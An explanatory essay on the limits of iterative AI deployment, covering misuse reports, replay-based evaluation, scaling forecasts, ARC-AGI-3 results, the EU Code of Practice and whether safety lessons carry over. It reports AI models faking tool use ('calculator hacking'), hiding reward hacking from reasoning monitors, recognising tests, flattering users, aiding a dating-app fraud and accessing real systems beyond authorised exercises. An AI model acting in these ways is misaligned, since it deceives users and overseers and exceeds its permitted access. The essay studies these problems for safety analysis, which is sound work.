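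Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found much the same. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising company that ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, to little effect. A laboratory can measure how well a model writes propaganda, but whether a campaign finds an audience depends on how people respond to it. These failures are only partly reassuring, because investigators may miss the campaigns that deceive the public best.

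AI-enabled cybercrime seems to be getting worse. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% had used it to move around inside a network after breaking in. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic included only cases with enough detail to assess and used its own risk score, so the increase may partly reflect which attackers it caught.

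The analysis also undermined security teams' common practice of judging attackers' skill by the number of techniques they used. With AI's help, the least skilled attackers now used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. The more dangerous attackers stood out because they had built software that let a model link the stages of an attack with little human input. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, had no entry for this, so a tester who worked through the catalogue before release could easily have missed it. Anthropic used the findings in designing safeguards for its most capable models, and those safeguards now detect and block some of this activity.

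Some frauds can't be recognized from any single conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who believed they were talking to humans. The studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play app, so Claude nearly always stayed in character, even in some exchanges where its own reasoning had identified the harm. A test of individual conversations would probably have passed most of them as harmless fiction.

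Safeguards on newer models have also pushed some misusers towards older ones, so these safeguards do little to stop misuse while the older models remain available. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and accuses its operators of using Claude's reasoning to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has since added a defence to its later model, Fable 5.1, that makes this reasoning harder to extract. When safeguards on Fable frustrated Zhipu, another Chinese developer, its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to a rival company's model, both of which they judged to be less well protected.

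Developers also see only their own part of an operation. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of an influence campaign once the campaign goes live. It found a Russian campaign in the Central African Republic through a tip from outside researchers, and WhatsApp provided the lead for the case in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models at different stages, in which case no single developer has the full record.

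Some users deliberately hide their activity. One hacker attacked European political parties and media for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity blended in with the customers' own. A platform serving virus researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude routed their requests through a service that kept no records. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

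### Turning conversations into tests

Developers cannot write tests for faults they have not thought of, so OpenAI has begun using AI models to search real conversations for them. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had models pick out ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec. In one, the user made an ambiguous request that might have meant deleting only certain cells in a spreadsheet, but ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, and the user lost all their data. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it could not do. Sheahan used people's moods only to decide which conversations to examine and did not train models to improve those moods, which avoids the mistake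 of April 2025.

Once staff know about a fault, they can collect requests that trigger it and test every new model on them. OpenAI's safety document for *GPT-5.4 Thinking* reports scores on hard cases of this sort. These scores help show whether a known weakness has improved, but not how often it will appear in ordinary use.

To estimate that, OpenAI replays ordinary conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a form of production evaluation, meaning a test built from the traffic of a live product. It works as follows:

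1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders count the known kinds.
4. After release, the same graders assess real conversations, and the researchers compare the results with their forecast.

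The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after that model's release.

In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the hard-case tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15, or as just under 7.

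For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model worked about as well as replaying. That assumption was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds, and replaying was no better overall on the measure Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. But replaying was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially, which are the cases a developer most needs warning of.

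The largest miss was "calculator hacking", the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that the researchers knew of in this traffic. GPT-5.1 had started using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI realised only in retrospect that a replay would have exposed this behaviour before release. The behaviour persisted in GPT-5.4, for which the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, and calculate that without those differences the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

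Replaying also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, which can make it behave differently than it would in real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified nearly all of the conventional tests. It labelled only 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to replay. The files and websites they originally used may have changed, and an untested model with access to live systems could do the damage that researchers want to predict. OpenAI therefore gave a second model the original records and code and had it imitate the tools. In a trial on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, another model did no better than chance at telling the real sessions from the imitations.

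The method still misses a lot. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It examines one reply at a time, so it is poorly suited to detecting harms that build up over weeks, such as dependence on a chatbot. The main study also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Old conversations contain only what people asked of the old model, so they reveal little about abilities nobody had yet tried to use.

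Outsiders can make rougher forecasts without access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Independent auditors therefore have some way to check a developer's forecasts, which matters if the developer would otherwise be the only one judging its mistakes.

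Replaying past conversations with a successor model weakens one argument for releasing it quickly. Developers need people to use some model before they have realistic conversations to replay. After that, they can find many of the successor's everyday faults before anyone outside the company encounters them.

### Training on what users keep

Developers can also train the next model on usage data, as happened with the thumbs ratings in April 2025. Usage can also end up in training data without a developer planning it, because people publish text and code they made with a model, usually the pieces they are happy with, and developers later gather web pages to train new models. GPT-3.5's training data, for instance, included text that people had produced with GPT-3 and shared online.

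Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, imitated this cycle with a small model, Qwen3 4B. They use "iterative deployment" more narrowly than OpenAI does, to mean the cycle of release, selection and retraining. They gave the model 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds: rearranging stacks of blocks, planning the work of Mars rovers, and Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a maze. A program discarded the wrong answers, standing in for users who share only what works. The researchers then trained each new generation of the model on the correct answers from all generations so far, keeping only the shortest plan for each puzzle.

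After five generations, the model solved 196% more block puzzles, 401% more rover puzzles and 196% more Sokoban puzzles than the original model, averaged over three runs. It had learned more than how to format its answers, since the original mostly found block-puzzle plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. The researchers measured progress on the same puzzles they used for training, so practice on those puzzles may explain some of the gain. Still, every solution in the training data came from the model or one of its earlier generations.

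Corrêa and colleagues also prove that the cycle is a form of reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, a standard method, each output changes the weights in proportion to its reward. Suppose an output earns 1 if people keep it and 0 if they discard it. The discarded outputs then contribute nothing, and the kept ones move the weights in the same direction as ordinary training on those outputs alone. (For outputs from earlier generations, the proof adds a correction for how likely the current model would be to produce them.)

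In the experiment, a program written by the researchers, rather than people, selected answers and rewarded correct ones. On the web, the reward is whatever makes people keep and share an answer, which nobody has chosen or specified. Corrêa and colleagues warn that this implicit reward could work against a model's safety training, and that biases in what people select could accumulate from one generation to the next. They did not demonstrate either effect, and their experiment used a small model and a flawless checker, conditions very different from those on the web.

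The April update makes the warning more plausible, however. OpenAI deliberately chose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward and tested the result, but still got unwanted sycophancy. It could undo the update within days because it had an earlier version to restore. If the same preference entered gradually through text that people shared online, the earlier versions might have it too.

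## How well earlier models predict the abilities of the next

OpenAI's second premise is that what developers learn from one model holds for its successor. This depends partly on whether they can predict the successor's abilities, because learning to guard one model against misuse prepares them for the next only if they know roughly what that model will be able to do. (Whether good behaviour carries over is a separate matter.) Developers can forecast a model's average performance very well, but its particular abilities much less well.

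### What a scaling law predicts

While a language model trains, developers track its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text.

As developers spend more computation on training, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it this form:

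$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here *L* is the model's final loss and *C* is compute, the amount of computation used to train it. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from fitting the curve to existing models. The irreducible loss, *c*, is the part that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The rest is reducible. Its size depends on *a*, and how fast it shrinks as compute grows depends on *b*, which is negative. If *b* were −0.05, for instance, ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by about 11%, and ten thousand times the compute by about 37%.

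OpenAI fitted this curve to small models trained in the same way as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. The forecast was very accurate.

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short programs, using the HumanEval problem set and smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It found that the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, also falls as a power law in compute. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

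The method works only for problems that each of the smaller models solves at least once in many attempts. It therefore can't forecast an ability that the smaller models lack altogether, which is the kind most likely to surprise a developer.

### Why loss is a poor guide to particular abilities

Loss is an average over all text, much of which is routine. A model might learn to complete a difficult proof by improving on a few tokens in every thousand, which would barely change the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a similar criticism, and reports that as models grow, performance improves steadily on some tasks, stops improving on others and gets worse on a few.

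GPT-4's exam results were just as uneven. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, results on a simulated bar exam rose from the bottom tenth of test takers to the top tenth, and scores in advanced school calculus rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. The score on the writing part of a graduate admissions test stayed the same, and the score on one school mathematics contest fell from 36 to 30 out of 150. No one could have predicted from OpenAI's forecasts of loss and coding which scores would rise, stay the same or fall. GPT-4 also did well at Hindsight Neglect, a task that involves judging whether a gamble was wise regardless of how it turned out, although larger models had previously done worse at it than smaller ones.

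The formula also covers only the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam performance came mostly from that phase. But later training can bring out latent abilities, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ widely as a result.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

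In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic problems right, but the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better.

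Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come largely from how researchers score the tests. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum if a single digit is wrong. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for close answers, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one of them exact match. In image models, they produced apparent emergence by choosing a harsh enough measure.

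A simple calculation helps show what they disagreed about. Suppose a task needs 50 steps in a row, a single mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model then completes the task with probability $p^{50}$. The table gives the results for this task, a shorter one and a longer one.

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
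|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

From each row to the next, the model makes a tenth as many mistakes per step. Schaeffer's side is right that this is steady progress, which anyone who measured single steps would have predicted. Wei's side is also right that a model that almost never finished the 50-step task now usually finishes it.

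For iterative deployment, whether the model completes the task usually matters more, because an attempted fraud or computer break-in that fails halfway may do little damage. People using the 90% model would hardly ever see it finish the 50-step task. Even a team that tested it 100 times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. So a developer could watch the public use this model for months and learn almost nothing about what its successor would make possible.

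Measuring the individual steps would have given a warning, but only to a developer who had already thought of the task and knew how to divide it into steps. This is a milder form of the information problem. The calculation also leaves out real models' ability to notice and repair their mistakes. A model that becomes good at this could suddenly succeed at long tasks even if it makes as many mistakes per step as before.

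### Attempts to forecast particular tasks

The same arithmetic can be turned into a forecasting method. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) starts from the tokens in a correct answer. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters produces the *i*th token correctly with probability $\exp(-c_iN^{-\alpha})$, where $c_i$ reflects how hard that token is and $\alpha$ how quickly larger models improve. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the chance of getting the whole answer right:

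$$\exp(-cN^{-\alpha}), \quad \text{where } c = c_1 + c_2 + \dots$$

This formula has the same form as OpenAI's rule for coding problems, with model size in place of compute. A longer answer has a larger *c*, so the success rate stays near zero until models are larger. Researchers who sample enough answers to measure success rates far below 1% can detect the early part of the curve while an ordinary test still shows zero. However, the derivation assumes that all the tokens become easier at the same rate and that a large enough model would get every one of them right.

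Real tasks often break such assumptions. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer and other colleagues, traced part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests. A model's score on these tests depends on how much probability it gives to the specific wrong answers offered as well as to the right one. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers, which the loss on correct text does not measure.

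Later results are mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple scaling trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. The results in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* are more encouraging. That paper trains a neural network, rather than fitting a fixed formula, to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, and it also worked on families of models it had not been trained on.

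That is a substantial improvement, and developers may be able to predict even better with their private data. But the network extrapolates from past accuracy, so it has the most data on tasks that earlier models have already been tested on. Its average error across many tasks can also be small even if its error is large on the one task that turns out to be dangerous.

### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 79% in eight months

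One surprise of 2026 came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that the nonprofit ARC Prize released in March. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% (ARC Prize, 2026, *Claude Opus 5*). In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached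 79% by then (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

Some of the most widely shared numbers make the jump look larger than it was. A model plays these games through a harness, software that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately basic and the same for every developer. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Many people compared that with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model had used the standard harness. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness, far more than it scored with the standard one at full effort.

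OpenAI had already shown how much the harness can affect a model's score. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it explained that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew too long, so the model had to keep working out each game afresh. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material instead of losing it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model.

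*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further with models that were already on the market. Its harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun games that went badly at first, and kept the better score. Anyone can study the public games, so these scores are not directly comparable with those on the hidden games. Still, with a harness, July's models could already do much of what seemed new in September.

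Even on the same harness, though, OpenAI's models improved quickly: GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra 62.7%. Whether the last step was a capability discontinuity, meaning a gain much larger than the trend suggested, depends on how one draws the trend. Adding the previous gain in percentage points again would have given a forecast of about 15%, far below the actual score, while multiplying by the previous growth factor again would have given a perfect score, well above it. With so few earlier models scoring above zero, forecasters had little evidence for choosing between the two methods.

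ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. Before launch, it had also wrongly predicted that AI would go on needing many more actions than people even after it learned to win. Astra with the second harness needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model has understood how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. That would help explain the steep rise, since a model that half understands the rules may score close to zero.

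### Steady averages can hide sudden gains

Scores on an older test, ARC-AGI-2, showed almost no sign of the change. On this set of still puzzles, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% and GPT-6 scored 95.0%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Both scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear. A good score on ARC-AGI-2 also did not imply even modest success on the new test, ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

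Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, produced similar jumps in other fields. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test run by the company Mercor, it scored 65.5%, while the four next-best models had scored between 40.8% and 45.3%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) describes this as the largest gain between consecutive leading models that the company has recorded. The margins of error were about six points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap.

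The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, while Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75%, so Fable 5 was a modest advance over its rival. Anthropic had also released several models between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, so the gap between their scores overstates the progress from any one model to the next. A forecaster who looks only at one company's models will see larger jumps than one who follows the whole field, so developers have good reason to study their rivals' releases as well as their own.

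Google DeepMind's figures suggest much smoother progress. In October 2026, the company said its internal index of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate, although its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). It attributed the extra gain to more compute and organisational investment.

This is consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 results, because an index combines many tests. If scores on a few of them rise sharply at any given time while others have levelled off, the total can still rise smoothly. Argon itself scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-3, in ARC Prize's list. The steady index is good evidence that models don't leap ahead at everything at once, and to that extent it supports OpenAI's picture of a continuous world. It helps a developer much less in predicting which dangerous task the next model will suddenly be able to complete.

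### When a rule lets one model vouch for another

Regulators also rely on comparisons between models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models and covers what the Act calls systemic risks, including loss of human control over a model, large cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Developers that sign the Code agree to fully assess such a model's risks before putting it on the market, but they can skip some of the work if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed.

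The comparison starts from a safe reference model. That model must either have gone on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the rules. The developer must also know the reference model well, which is assumed under the Code if the developer built it, and must have no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

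For each risk, the new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to suspect an increase.

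The developer must leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty in the comparison and justify it in its report to the AI Office. In return, it does not need to have independent outsiders test the model for that risk before release, or give them free access afterwards to look for problems. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also stop sending the AI Office an updated report every six months. The Code also exempts developers of similarly safe models from publishing a summary of the report. The developer must still identify the model's risks and test it internally.

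The provision is narrower than its name suggests because it excludes clearly more capable successors. A developer therefore can't use it to argue that GPT-6 is safe because GPT-5.6 was. It mainly helps with smaller, cheaper or lightly revised models, for which repeating every test would often waste effort. It seems reasonable for those models, and it relies much less on the earlier model than iterative deployment does.

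Iterative deployment could still fail where small differences in test scores reflect large differences in ability. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, a quick test may show a gain of less than one point, which a developer could honestly regard as minor. On a task where 50 steps must all succeed, the same gain raises the success rate from 61% to 95%. A test can also hide a difference when both models score near the maximum, as GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 did on ARC-AGI-2. And two models may score alike on a basic harness but very differently on a better one built after release.

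The Code addresses some of these problems. Tests must get as much out of a model as likely misusers could, and the developer must consider known differences between models as well as their scores. But the developer makes these judgements itself, and a favourable judgement removes the outside testers best placed to find a mistake in it. The Code also doesn't clearly rule out using a model that qualified by comparison as the reference for another. If developers may do this, a series of minor gains could add up to a major one. When a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time when some scores rise from 8% to 63% in two months.

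Elsewhere, the Code requires developers to forecast progress rather than assume it will be smooth. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far, and include open-ended tests to discover unexpected abilities. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting complained that nobody at the regulator, the AI Office, had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development, and recommended that it set up a unit to do so.

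OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the Code and a similar Californian law, relies less on accurate forecasts. OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better ways to use the model. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. It can relax the precautions later if they prove unnecessary.

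## Whether safety lessons survive a jump in capability

A developer that could predict exactly what its next model will be able to do would still need to know how that model will behave. For OpenAI's second premise to hold, if a model is honest, its successor should be too, and a safeguard that works on the first should work on the second. Some safety lessons are findings about a particular model, such as that it does not sabotage the work people give it. Others are methods, such as a way of training models to refuse dangerous requests. A finding can go out of date while the method behind it keeps working.

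Developers already rely on such lessons in their formal safety arguments. In 2025 Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low, and argued that the same judgement would apply to future models within certain limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' safety arguments about them, recounts this in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic cited experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its current models have no severe hidden misalignment, meaning unwanted aims that tests have missed. It also listed weaknesses in its case, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

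A lesson can fail to carry over for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

### New abilities bring new failures

Some safety failures, such as breaking into the wrong computer, can appear only once a model is capable enough to cause them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this happen with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, a standard hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, as it usually did, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

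AISI no longer leaves the internet connected by default. The old practice was probably reasonable when models were too weak to do much with a connection. The lesson could fail even if nobody had misread the earlier tests, because the models had become more capable. A developer can guard against this by reassessing what each new model could do wrong, but that requires some idea of the model's abilities, which are hard to predict.

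### Good behaviour from models that could do little harm

A model with the aims its developer intended may behave identically to one that would act against its developer if it expected to succeed, as long as the second model understands that for now it would fail. A weak model's good behaviour may therefore be partly a result of its weakness.

The main difficulty with the reassurance METR gave about Anthropic's models in October 2026 is that it may not hold for more capable models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called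 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

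Their conclusion gives little assurance about a successor. A model's risk can be low because it can't do the harm, because it wouldn't, or because someone would stop it. Here the main reason was limited capability, which is little evidence of whether a more capable model would do harm or be stopped. If the main reason had been good alignment training, Anthropic could at least have repeated the training on the next model and checked whether it worked again. A developer can't expect the next model to have the same limits, because it builds that model to be more capable.

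There were signs by then that this protection was weakening. Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in 2025 to "low" in August 2026. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The next model won't necessarily be dangerous, but its developer has to make the safety case again and can rely less on the model's limitations to do so.

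### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness makes it harder to find out how even the current model behaves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That figure alone does not show that the model believed this or behaved differently because of it, but nearly all the evidence from the test comes from runs in which the model had considered the possibility.

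METR had already raised the problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened their results (METR, 2026). In a November lecture, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano went further, saying that AI systems were already adjusting their behaviour to what they believed an evaluator was looking for, according to Gibbs (2026).

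Test recognition distorts comparisons between model generations most of all. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of its tests, it will misbehave in 5% of them. If its successor recognises 96%, it will misbehave in only 0.4%, even though it behaves just as badly in real use. A developer comparing the scores would conclude that its alignment training had become more than ten times as effective.

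Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model that thinks it is in an exercise may do things it would otherwise avoid, so training models to ignore whether they are in a test would not obviously make them safer.

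People can also disagree about what such an incident shows. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the cases were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fixing the network settings would also protect the successor if they were the whole problem, but if the model was too willing to keep going when something looked wrong, the more capable successor may have the same fault.

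More realistic tests, such as OpenAI's replayed conversations, help with part of this problem, but the most worrying behaviour involves agents, whose actions are harder to replay.

### New training methods

Developers change how they train models as well as how large they make them. In a passage of its 2025 statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI described models that reason at length before answering as a new paradigm, and said it wanted to learn how to make them safe by studying real use. So the company did not assume that lessons from older chatbots would be enough.

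One of those lessons was that developers can train a model to stop writing objectionable things. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on a model's written reasoning. The model was learning to solve programming tasks, and it sometimes cheated by making the automatic checks pass without solving the problem. It often wrote down its intention to cheat first, so a second model that read the reasoning could catch it. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

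The older method still worked in the sense that it removed the objectionable text, which had been the problem with chatbots. But with a reasoning model, that text was also the developer's best evidence of the problem, so removing it took the evidence away.

A new training method can also reward different faults. OpenAI learned from its sycophantic update of April 2025 to be careful with users' thumbs-up ratings. Training a model on automatic checks rewards flattery less and fooling the checks more. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a similar worry from Christiano's lectures, that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

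Tests of alignment could have the same fault. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies publish scores on various alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. She adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

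### The sharp left turn and the first critical try

Each of these failures could be an ordinary engineering problem that developers find and fix. Two researchers at MIRI, the institute that objected to OpenAI's approach of learning by doing, think the failures will all happen at the same time, at the worst possible moment.

Nate Soares named this idea the "sharp left turn" in 2022. He expects AI systems at some point to begin working very well in areas far from their training, much as humans came to reshape the world while chimpanzees did not. He also expects their alignment to carry over much less well, so that they lose many of the good properties they had before.

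Soares's reason is that experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken aims. An AI with a wrong theory of how bridges bear weight will build bridges that fall down, so anything that makes it better at getting results will tend to improve its theory too. But an AI can pursue the wrong aims as effectively as the right ones, so getting better results doesn't require better aims. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and under ancestral conditions their desires served that end well enough. Once people were clever enough to invent contraception, they used it, because they had never wanted descendants as such.

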